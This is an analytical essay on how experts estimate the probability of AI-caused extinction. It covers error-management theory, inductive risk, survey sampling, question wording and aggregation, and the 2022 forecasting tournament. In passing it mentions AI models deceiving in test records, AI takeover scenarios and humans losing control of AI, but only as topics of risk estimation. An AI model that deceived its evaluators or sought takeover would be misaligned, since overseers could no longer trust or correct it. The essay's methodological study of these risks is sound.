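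Haselton and Buss (2009), in *Error management theory and the evolution of misbeliefs*, had already argued that many of these biases probably involve false beliefs. A man who overestimates a woman's interest may find the motivation to court her and overcome his fear of rejection, and sometimes his courtship will win over a woman who was not interested at first. Winning her over is a different kind of benefit, because the belief helps to make itself true. Motivation is a weaker reason for holding a false belief. Jefferson (2017), in *Born to be Biased?*, considers someone who thinks she has a 40% chance of success when the chance is really 20%. If trying is her best option given what she stands to gain and lose, the accurate figure would also justify it. Jefferson allows that the error may make a calculated risk easier to take, but then it is compensating for reluctance, and a person who could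 act on the accurate figure would not need it.

Two papers in the same 2013 issue of a biology journal took the argument further. In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) found earlier explanations inadequate. They agreed that a distorted belief can be part of the best available design, but thought that showing this would require studying how decision-making mechanisms evolved and what those mechanisms could not do. They also warned that evidence is hard to collect, because a cognitive bias is something the affected individual experiences. In the other paper, Johnson and colleagues listed several constraints that might have favoured biased beliefs. A fixed bias may be faster and use less energy than a calculation, and it may have been easier to evolve from what the brain already had. Natural selection can also get stuck at a fairly good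 design if every path to a better one passes through worse ones.

These are good reasons to expect biased beliefs in an animal that hears a rustle, but they apply poorly to a considered estimate of AI risk. An expert has weeks to think and can record the probability separately from the costs. Merging the two is an avoidable mistake, which the error costs make tempting but don't justify.

More recent work gives present incentives a larger role than inherited distortions. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, modelled people who choose one after another, each with a private clue and a view of earlier choices. A bias made them misread clues in favour of the state in which errors cost more. Unless the bias was strong, beliefs still tended to move in the right direction. But even slightly unequal costs changed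 choices substantially. In the paper's experiment, participants also shifted toward the less costly error, while a prompt meant to trigger the tendency to see minds behind events had no detectable effect on their choices. The prompt may have been too weak, but the result gives little support to the idea that an ancient habit of seeing hostile agents lies behind people's judgments of AI.

Fox (2024), in *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt*, proposes that people learn such biases during their lives. In Fox's account, people unconsciously set a standard of evidence for each belief according to which error they have come to fear. Fox points to studies in which women past menopause, and women who especially want a committed relationship, do not show the usual doubt about men's intentions. A learned bias would more easily explain why experts and superforecasters differ,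 which the previous section found hard to explain with an inherited one. People who spend years thinking about missed catastrophes could come to require less evidence of danger than people whose forecasting scores suffer equally from errors in either direction.

This is the best version of the charge of bias that error management offers, but it is still a conjecture. Fox's model concerns the standard for believing something, and a person can lower that standard without changing the probability they would state. The model can also fit almost any case. Fox reports finding none that contradicts it, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds if the fears that explain each case are plausible guesses made afterwards. The model applies just as well to a sceptic who has learned to fear looking foolish.

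### Whether scientists can leave error costs out

The argument so far has assumed that an expert can estimate a probability without thinking about the costs of error. Philosophers of science have disputed this since the 1950s under the name of inductive risk, the chance of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, we should want to be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable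 chain reaction, and whether they had ever explicitly asked themselves this.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that if accepting a hypothesis requires judging how bad an error would be, then scientists should stop accepting and rejecting hypotheses and just assign them probabilities. Jeffrey's main reason is that the harm from an error depends on how the hypothesis is used. If a batch of polio vaccine is wrongly believed to contain no active virus, the harm depends on whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, and one probability might be high enough for the monkeys and too low for the children. A scientist who tried to adjust the probability for the harm of error would have to know every use that anybody would make of it. A probability of extinction from AI could inform decisions ranging from an afternoon of safety testing to a worldwide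 ban, so no single adjustment could suit them all.

Jeffrey also shows that a person can be committed to a course of action without believing that it will succeed. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates admits that he isn't sure of everything he has said about inquiry but insists that people should inquire anyway. Jeffrey reads this as a claim about expected value, and uses illustrative numbers to show how inquiry can be worthwhile even with only a 0.1% chance of leading to knowledge. A researcher who devotes a career to preventing a disaster can reason the same way.

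Rudner anticipated the proposal that scientists should only report probabilities. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability of p accepts the hypothesis that the probability is p, and that whether to accept a hypothesis depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. His argument is stronger for calculated probabilities than for personal degrees of confidence. A skater can be four times as confident that the ice will hold as that it will break without accepting any hypothesis about her own confidence. But a research team that publishes a calculated probability has to decide that it has checked the calculation enough, and it should check more thoroughly if it expects the figure to affect lives.

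The philosopher Heather Douglas makes a more troublesome objection to Jeffrey. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, she argues that error costs also enter the choices scientists make before they report any probability. They have to choose a method and decide how to treat unclear evidence, and a different choice would have made one kind of error more likely and the other less. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, adds that when advisers report their results, they have to put them in a form policymakers can use. An expert whose opinion is "somewhere between 0.5% and 10%" may have to enter a single number in a survey. The evidence does not determine which number, so the expert's feelings about the two errors may decide it.

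### Where error costs enter an AI risk estimate

Estimates of AI risk involve all of these choices, though to different degrees. A forecaster first has to decide which scenarios to consider. One who dreads missing a disaster will keep looking for more ways AI could cause one, while one who dreads a false alarm may stop at the first few that seem well understood. Adding a scenario can raise the total probability but can't lower it, unless the forecaster had already reserved some probability for scenarios not yet thought of. So the first forecaster is likely to give a higher total, even if both would judge each scenario identically.

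People may also choose a wide definition because they don't want to overlook anything terrible, but this need not mislead anyone if they report the definition with the number. In the 2022 tournament, the organisers set the definition of AI extinction for everyone, so it can't explain the gap between 3% and 0.38%. The gap could come from a difference in the scenarios the two groups thought of or in how they read the evidence.

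Small adjustments multiply in a model with several steps. Suppose a forecaster divides the path to extinction into five steps, each with a 50% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The product is about 3.1%. If the forecaster leans toward caution and enters 60% at each step, the product is 7.8%, and with 40% at each step it is 1.0%. None of the five adjustments looks unreasonable alone, but the cautious total is nearly eight times the reassuring one, which is about the size of the gap in the tournament.

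Evidence can include a safety margin before it reaches the forecaster. For example, a reviewer might read 1,000 records of an AI model's behaviour in tests and find 10 clear cases of deception and 40 ambiguous ones, of which about a quarter are probably deception. The best estimate is 20 cases, or 2%. A reviewer who counts every ambiguous case, because overlooking deception would be dangerous, reports 5%. A forecaster may then raise the estimate for safety, and a government may apply a low threshold to the result. All three have then allowed for the same danger, perhaps without knowing that the others did.

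Douglas is right that choices like these are unavoidable, but most of them don't have to lean toward caution. The reviewer could report the 10 clear cases and the 40 ambiguous ones separately, with the estimate that a quarter of the ambiguous ones are real. The forecaster could enter a best guess at each step and leave an explicit allowance for unknown scenarios. The main choice left is when to stop investigating, and it is proper to consider error costs there because further work takes time and a serious mistake is worse than the delay. Rudner himself thought objectivity required scientists to be precise about their value judgments. An estimate can be closer to or further from Jeffrey's ideal of a probability unaffected by error costs, and an informal p(doom) is the hardest kind to assess because its author usually hasn't written down any of the steps.

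### What error costs can show about an expert

Fearing a miss more than a false alarm doesn't necessarily make people overestimate danger. A critic who argues that AI experts have this fear, and that their 3% is therefore too high, is relying on that weak link. McKay and Efferson show that a person may act more cautiously because they think the danger is more probable, because they think the costs of the two errors differ by more, or because they have become more confident that the costs differ at all. A mixture of these can also make someone more cautious, even if one of the three has moved toward less caution. Someone who sees only the cautious behaviour therefore can't infer how probable the person thinks the danger is. If a researcher leaves a well-paid job and campaigns for a pause, we learn that the researcher takes the expected harm seriously, but not whether they think its probability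 is 1% or 50%.

The outcome of a decision also does not reveal what the person believed. Efferson and colleagues imagine a bet that pays $10,000 with a probability of 1% and loses $1 otherwise. Anyone who accepts will probably lose a dollar but should accept anyway, because the expected gain is about $99. Losing the bet is no sign that the person expected to win. Similarly, a precaution that turns out to have been unnecessary is no sign that its supporters overestimated the threat.

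Error costs can help explain a bias once someone has found it by other means. If AI experts' forecasts about dated events turned out to be consistently too alarming, fear of missing a danger would be a natural explanation and would suggest what to change. But error costs can't establish that the bias exists, because they could just as easily explain why experts who fear ridicule would underestimate the risk.

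The origin of a belief also does not settle whether it is true. A man might think the ice on a lake is thin only because his mother was always afraid of ice, and the ice might still be thin. But the origin of his belief does affect how much other people should rely on it. If he would have called the ice thin whatever its condition, his warning is equally probable whether the ice is thin or thick. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the warning should neither raise nor lower anyone's estimate. Similarly, a reader who became convinced that fear alone had produced the experts' 3% should return to whatever the remaining evidence supports, which might be 0.38%, 3%, or higher.

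### Telling a threshold from a probability

A pedestrian may look both ways before crossing a road they believe is clear, because looking takes little effort and being hit would be far worse. If they had to stake their life on whether a car was coming, they would say the road was clear, because both errors would then be equally bad and only their belief would matter. We can find out what people believe by asking them in a setting where neither error is worse than the other.

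Paying the same for either kind of correct guess may not be enough to test whether a belief is biased. McKay and Efferson discuss an experiment with equal payments in which people watched a series of hits and misses on a computer and guessed what would come next. The participants expected streaks. But the series was as random as coin tosses, so every way of guessing earned the same on average, and even someone who knew it was random had no reason not to guess streaks. A good test also has to make an accurate belief pay better than a biased one. Proper scoring rules, which reward forecasters for stating their real probabilities, meet both conditions, but they require an outcome that someone will be alive to score.

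In conversation, the clearest sign that a stated probability is really a threshold for action is that the speaker defends it by pointing to the stakes. "At least 10%, because we can't afford to be wrong" gives a reason for acting but no reason for 10%. Another sign is that the figure changes when a precaution becomes cheaper or more expensive while the evidence stays the same. "More than 10%" can mean either that the speaker's probability is above 10% or that the risk is above a level the speaker considers intolerable, and the listener has to ask which. Calling a risk "negligible" also often depends on a threshold that the speaker has never stated. The following questions help to separate probabilities from thresholds.

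| Question | Answer if the figure is a probability | Answer if it is a threshold or contains a margin for safety |
|---|---|---|
| What evidence would make you halve it? | Particular observations or results | The stakes are too high to go lower |
| Suppose that a mistake in either direction did equal harm. What figure would you give? | The same one | A different one |
| How likely is it that the disaster does not happen? | A figure that brings the total to 100% | A figure that doesn't fit the first |
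| Below what probability would you drop this precaution? | A separate number, which differs between precautions | The same number, or none |
| If you call the risk negligible, is it below 1 in 1,000? Below 1 in a million? | A rough limit | It isn't worth discussing |

Someone can give a suspicious answer for a good reason. The cost of a precaution, for instance, can legitimately affect the probability of disaster, because people are less likely to take an expensive precaution and disaster is more likely if they don't. Christiano's estimates from the autumn of 2026 depended heavily on whether developers slowed down. The questioner can remove this complication by asking how likely the disaster would be if nobody took the precaution, then how likely if everyone did. A decision-maker also needs the difference between the two answers to work out how much harm the precaution would prevent.

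## Checking what a survey figure measures

Even when experts give sincere probabilities with no safety margin, a survey figure may not measure what a reader assumes. Between 2023 and 2026, three groups estimated the chance of human extinction or of humanity's permanent disempowerment. The median was 5% among people who publish AI research, 25% among people who lead work on existential risk, and about 50% among people arriving for a Harvard talk on why AI might kill everyone. A reader who sees only one of these figures could mistake it for the expert view. Before comparing it with the 3% from the 2022 tournament, we need to know whom the organisers asked, who replied, what the question said and how the replies were combined into one number.

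The 5% is the most widely quoted of the three. It comes from AI Impacts, a research group whose lead researcher, Katja Grace, ran surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which produced the 5%. The figure therefore describes what researchers thought in October 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's launch. In June 2026, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on method still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon".

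### The people on the mailing list

AI Impacts tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). It collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. This method leaves the organisers little room to pick people whose views they already know. It also defines an "expert" as someone who can get a technical paper through peer review. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents have no known skill at forecasting and may know little about the non-technical factors that will affect AI.

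Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey's list of venues left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Researchers there might well be less concerned with extinction. AI Impacts had already widened the list from two venues to six, and respondents from the original two gave answers very similar to everyone else's. But the four new venues were also technical, so this similarity is weak evidence of how AI ethics researchers would answer.

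A University College London team used a broader list for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The list contained 165,226 people who had posted AI preprints online between January 2020 and February 2024, including people in other sciences who apply AI and social scientists who study it. The team emailed a random 99,516 of them in the summer of 2024.

The other two groups were much narrower. The 25% comes from 59 people at a February 2026 summit for leaders in work on existential risk, nearly all of whom must have already thought the danger worth working on. None answered below 5%. The Harvard figure comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was presenting his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at the event, and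 about 180 people chose to attend. About half of the final sample of 89 worked outside universities, 15% were retired, and only 10 people described their knowledge of the subject as expert.

Expertise alone does not explain the three medians. The Harvard audience gave higher estimates than the safety leaders did, and within that audience, people who had read a lot about AI risk arrived with about the same estimates as people who had read little.

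### The people who replied

AI Impacts received 2,778 replies from its 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined to take part. If enough sceptics refuse because they dislike the questions, the survey loses their low answers and its result will be too high, even if everyone who took part answered honestly.

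A modest difference between the people who replied to the 2023 survey and those who didn't could bring the headline median below 5%. Among respondents, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If 48% of nonrespondents would have done the same, the median for everyone on the list would fall below 5%. A much larger difference would be needed to change the broader finding that many people on the list give such an outcome at least a 5% chance. Even if nonrespondents were only half as likely as respondents to do so, the share for the whole list would still be a third.

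Grace's reply on method gives several reasons to think the difference is modest. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the organisers offered $50 to attract people with no particular interest in it. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit when extinction came up. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so the share who work on AI safety is probably no higher than about 10%.

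Her best evidence is that respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought had a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. These respondents seem unlikely to have taken part to raise the alarm. However, people tend to answer in round numbers, and when many answers are exactly 5%, two groups can share that median even if their other answers differ a good deal. Grace and colleagues also report that people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers. Extra participation by worried researchers would therefore raise the mean even if it left the median unchanged.

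Other gaps in participation affect the result in different directions. Women replied at about 66% of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers on the list. People who had been undergraduates in Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate and had higher medians for extinction or disempowerment, so the result would have been higher if more of them had replied. Mitchell's reason for ignoring her invitation was unrelated to AI risk. She doesn't usually answer strangers who email to ask for more work, and she suspects that surveys like this one attract junior people and people keen to be heard.

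Response rates also depend on what the organisers count. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, while AI Impacts gives 4% for the same survey, and both figures are correct. Of the 99,516 people O'Donovan and colleagues emailed, 7,595 started the survey (7.6%) and 5,318 finished it (5.3%), and the team analysed 4,260 of the finished responses (4.3%). The comparable figures for AI Impacts' own survey are 15% who entered any answer and 14% who reached the last question. AI Impacts' response rate was therefore two or three times as high, depending on the count, whereas its own comparison implies nearly four times.

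### The wording

AI Impacts asked about extinction in several ways. Each respondent received one of the first three versions below at random, and nearly all also received the fourth.

| What AI Impacts asked about in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
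| Extinction or similar disempowerment because humans can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, once machines outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The number in the third row should be no higher than the number in the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, but it is the highest of all. The gap in means is 3.2 percentage points, more than two and a half times its standard error of about 1.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the 2022 survey had the same reversal (20.5% against 15.7%). Naming a cause probably makes the disaster easier to imagine. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam who regretted taking the survey, complained to Scientific American that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. He may be right that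 vague questions get poor answers, but respondents gave higher estimates when the question did specify a mechanism.

The fourth version instead lowered people's answers. Largely the same respondents averaged about 17% across the first three versions and 9% on this one, although an "extremely bad" outcome sounds at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment. One likely reason is that respondents had to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, so any percentage they gave to catastrophe had to be taken from another outcome. Another is that some people don't regard disempowerment as extremely bad.

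Adding a 100-year limit to the question lowered the mean by less than two percentage points, which could mean that respondents expect nearly all the danger this century or that they paid little attention to the limit. The surveys give some reason to suspect inattention. Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers' combined forecast for when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but the mean for extinction or disempowerment only rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. That question had no deadline, so the two estimates didn't have to move together, but someone who worked out the risk from a timeline would probably have noticed that there was now less time to prepare.

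Dietterich objected to the framing as a whole. He told Scientific American that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that for some of them respondents had to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task will be built. He thought that almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion, and that few respondents were carefully analyzing the risks.

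The complaint about assumptions applies to the fourth row, where the probability is conditional. If someone thinks such machines are 60% likely, and that disaster is 5% likely if they arrive, their answers imply only a 3% chance of disaster by that route. The complaint doesn't apply to the first three rows, which include no such assumption and have higher means. The claim that any answer would have sounded alarming is too strong, since a median of one in a million would have reassured most people. Dietterich's criticism that the answers lacked careful analysis is hard to rebut, because respondents didn't have to show any reasoning, and Grace herself calls the figures rough estimates that should prompt more dedicated study.

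Grace claims less for the survey than critics sometimes suppose. She argues that it shows some people who work in AI do worry about extinction, whatever the exact probability, so the public can't take comfort from the old claim that none do. She also told the magazine that asking about existential risk shouldn't exclude asking about everything else, and half the respondents considered misinformation, inequality and other everyday harms before the survey first mentioned extinction. Some critics noted that AI Impacts gets money from funders who campaign on existential risk. Grace replied that such work is easy to fund, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went on payments meant to reduce bias.

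The timeline questions provide the clearest evidence that wording matters. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every *occupation* by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. Asking for a year instead of a probability also halved the expected wait for the task milestone, from 34 years to 17. Grace and colleagues conclude that even the combined answers aren't an accurate guide to the future.

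### Extinction, disempowerment and hidden conditions

Newspapers reported the 5% as the chance that AI wipes out humanity. The question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment, and AI Impacts admits that nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between the two. Some wrote comments about outcomes other than extinction. The division could matter a lot, because in the estimates Paul Christiano published in 2023, most humans died in only half of AI takeovers. The tournament's experts estimated the probability that the human population would fall below 5,000 by 2100. Someone could consistently give 3% to that outcome and 5%, or 15%, to AI Impacts' question.

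The summit's question was broader still, covering extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and did not mention AI as the cause. One attendee said most of their probability came from events such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, though one that might not make the future bad. It would be wrong to quote the 25% as the safety leaders' probability that AI kills everyone, or even that AI takes over.

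Kestin and Soares copied the wording of AI Impacts' most general question but told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded by outside intervention. Like Christiano's "coin flip" in Toronto, this assumption excludes futures in which governments step in. Suppose a respondent thought the risk was 50% without intervention and 5% with it, and expected intervention in half of all futures. Her overall probability would be 27.5%, but her survey answer would fall in the 40% to 60% band. Kestin and Soares list this assumption as one of several reasons their figures can't be compared directly with the researchers' 5%.

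### Worries and policy preferences

The London survey's 3% is a share of people rather than a probability, though readers could easily confuse it with the tournament's figure. O'Donovan and colleagues asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3.4% of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%) were all more common. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam presents this as evidence that AI researchers mostly aren't concerned about existential risk. Karanam was the main person who read and classified the answers.

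A question about people's single greatest worry can't show that they are unconcerned about everything else, just as asking drivers what annoys them most can't show how likely they think a fatal crash is. Misinformation is already happening, so a researcher can reasonably name it first and still put a 5% chance on extinction. AI Impacts' respondents did something very similar. Of the eleven scenarios they were asked about, the spread of false information worried the most people, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of worsening inequality. The two surveys are compatible, and both suggest that researchers worry about much more than extinction.

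The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Its example of a safety fear is a respondent who thought human-level AI was approaching and that "we are not ready". Adding these four categories to the 3.4% gives 12%. That is an upper limit on the share of answers about the same broad danger, because an answer could have up to three labels and some of these respondents had other things in mind. Twelve per cent would still be a minority, but it would rank above malicious use.

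O'Donovan and colleagues make a better argument against AI Impacts when they say that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and leaves no room for concerns the organisers didn't think of. An open question is a good way to discover such concerns, but a decision-maker can't use the answers to determine whether the probability of extinction is above or below a threshold for acting.

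Support for slowing AI development is weak evidence of respondents' p(doom), because it also depends on what they expect to lose from a slowdown. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable systems. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 34.7% said slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, while 38.4% preferred faster progress. Opinion has probably shifted since then, perhaps a great deal, but these figures don't measure the shift, because the 2023 question was about global AI progress in general and didn't offer stopping as an option. Measuring it would require putting the same question to the same kind of sample and getting a similar response rate.

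### The answer format

The answer format can matter even more than the question. Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, asked college graduates about existential risk in two formats. Some gave a percentage. Others first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". According to Grace and colleagues, the answers were nearly six orders of magnitude apart. A change of that size turns 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million.

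The experiment doesn't show which format is better. A box for percentages may make 1% feel like the smallest sensible answer, while a list of freak accidents may make people think the organisers expect a tiny number. The second group had both the examples and the different units, so we can't tell which caused the drop. Karger has acknowledged that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the figures could be too high or too low.

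AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its result. Someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also answered 10% or more, and it would be odd if all of them had meant a tiny chance. If seeing a few examples of rare events were enough to permanently lower people's estimates, researchers who had spent longer on the subject should have come across such examples and given lower numbers, but they gave similar or somewhat higher ones.

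The first two points rule out the idea that the 5% is a rounding error, but not the possibility that the scale raises everybody's answers, including the 10s and 20s. The last point is better evidence, although people who already think the danger is large are more likely to spend time on it. AI researchers, most of whom use probabilities in their work, seem unlikely to shift their answers by a factor of nearly a million. A factor of ten is easier to believe, and would be larger than the gap between the tournament's experts and superforecasters. The format can't explain that gap, since both groups answered the same question in the same way.

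Kestin and Soares had respondents choose from seven bands instead of writing in a number. The lowest was "under 5%", labelled "very unlikely or impossible", so a person who believed 3% and a person who believed one in a billion would have ticked the same answer. Four of the seven bands were at or above 40%, and the middle one was "roughly a coin flip". Respondents often take the middle of a scale as the normal answer, which may account for some of the audience's 50%. It can't explain the whole difference between the audience and the AI researchers, because people who come to hear about extinction are bound to be unusual.

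### From many answers to one

The 1,321 answers to AI Impacts' most general question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Both are correct summaries. The median is the middle answer and ignores how far away the others are. Every high answer raises the mean, and one person who enters 50% adds as much to it as five hundred people who enter 0.1%.

Choosing between the mean and the median can reverse a decision. If a precaution is worth taking only when the risk is above 10%, it is justified by the mean but not by the median. The mean is the right figure for someone who considers every respondent equally likely to be right, because the average result of picking one at random and believing them is 16.2%. That assumption is generous if some people entered 50 because they had no idea. The median is less sensitive to such answers, but it would also be less sensitive to those of a well-informed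 minority who had noticed a real danger.

The median, mean and geometric mean of the same answers can differ widely. Suppose five people answer 0.0001%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. Their median is 1% and their mean is about 12%. Their geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude instead of the percentages, is about 0.35%. If the most sceptical person switches from one in a million to one in ten billion, the median stays the same and the mean barely changes, but the geometric mean falls to about 0.055%. A single answer of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero.

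Real panels disagree even more than this one. Among the 88 superforecasters behind the tournament's 0.38%, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Nearly all of the AI specialists in the same tournament gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty. The median of such widely spread estimates does not indicate a consensus. The summit's answers differed by smaller ratios but still ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

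Medians can also exaggerate small changes. After hearing Soares speak and then answer questions for about an hour, the Harvard audience's median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the bands, rose by only about 6 points. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Most of the movement came from people who knew less about the subject. None of the ten self-described experts went up and two went down, but ten people are too few to show that expertise makes people harder to persuade. A small change could also have moved the 10% median in AI Impacts' question about losing control. Of the people who saw the question, 51.4% answered 10% or more, so if only a few of them had answered 5% instead, the median would probably have been 5% as well.

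Sometimes a survey average is reported as the probability of an event when the question asked for something else. The Forecasting Research Institute later set up a standing panel of experts, and one early question described several scenarios for AI progress and asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the closest match to reality. The panel's first report presented the average answer as the probability of the scenario. But a forecaster who is certain that exactly a quarter of the panel will choose the fastest scenario answers 25%, and so does one who thinks there is a one-in-four chance that everybody will choose it and otherwise nobody will. Averaging can't distinguish these answers, even though the first forecaster gives the scenario no chance of becoming the panel's majority view and the second gives it a 25% chance.

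The surveys in this section can each support some conclusions, provided nobody treats their figures as answers to the same question.

| Survey | People | Question | Figure | What it can be used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Showing that many AI researchers took the risk seriously in 2023 |
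| O'Donovan and colleagues, summer 2024 | Authors of AI preprints | Greatest single worry about AI | 3% name existential risk | Ranking researchers' concerns |
| Existential-risk summit, February 2026 | 59 leaders in the field | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, any cause | Median 25%, mean 34% | Describing opinion inside that field |
| Kestin and Soares, March 2026 | 89 people at a book talk | As in 2023, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | Median band 40–60% before, 60–80% after | Studying how a talk changes an audience's views |
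| Sandle, November 2026 | AI researchers | Policy on frontier AI | More than half for slowing or stopping | A first sign of support for a slowdown, to check against the original questionnaire |

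## Comparing experts with superforecasters

The people in those surveys answered different questions, so their answers can't establish whether experts see more danger than other careful judges would. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, designed its 2022 tournament to allow that comparison. It asked experts and superforecasters the same questions, with the same definitions and deadlines, then gave them four months to try to persuade each other.

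### The tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Williams, who wrote up part of the results with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some summaries swap the two numbers, which must be wrong because 88 superforecasters answered the question about AI extinction. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues write in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the experts included well-published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and generalists who study existential risk at think tanks. The 3% for AI extinction is the median among the experts whose subject was AI.

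The tournament had four stages. Participants first estimated probabilities alone and wrote down their reasons. The organisers later grouped them into teams, where they discussed each other's reasons and revised their forecasts. Each team also wrote a shared page giving the best argument for its median forecast, arguments for higher and lower ones, and the points its members couldn't agree on.

Paying people for accuracy is easy when a question resolves soon but impractical when it resolves in 2100. For the distant questions, the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will answer, and score better the closer they come. It also gave prizes for persuasive written reasons. Reciprocal scoring rewards people for understanding what others think, so it can't penalise a mistake that everyone shares. The institute is still testing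 whether people who do well at it also make better long-range forecasts.

The table gives the medians for 2100. The AI figures come from Rosenberg and colleagues, and the figures for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The nuclear war figures come from a reader's comment on that announcement.

| Outcome by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
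|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| AI extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

The institute notes that the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war in percentage points, but as a ratio, the gap on extinction by nuclear war was almost as large as the gap on extinction by AI. Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. So part of the gap may have nothing to do with AI. The experts may think civilisation is fragile, or the superforecasters may give very small probabilities for any kind of extinction. Ratios between such small probabilities are unreliable, but a critic who blames the experts' 3% on something peculiar to AI research, such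 as hype, has to explain why the nuclear experts' estimates exceeded the superforecasters' by nearly the same factor.

The groups disagreed much less about what to do. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI. The superforecasters put AI second, after nuclear war, only when they imagined distributing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks. As the thresholds in the earlier sections suggest, a person can put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.38% and still want more work on preventing it.

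### Four months without convergence

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were methodically weighing weak evidence about the future. They argue that it is less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and felt freer to do so on questions where the outcome could not embarrass them. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried the others were about the long run.

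Overestimating other people's worry is the closest thing in the tournament to a measured error on a long-range question, and the error is in the direction of alarm. But someone can overestimate how many colleagues share her fear and still be right about AI. The extreme long-range forecasts are weaker evidence of bias, because anyone who expects the danger to come from systems not yet built should give ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100.

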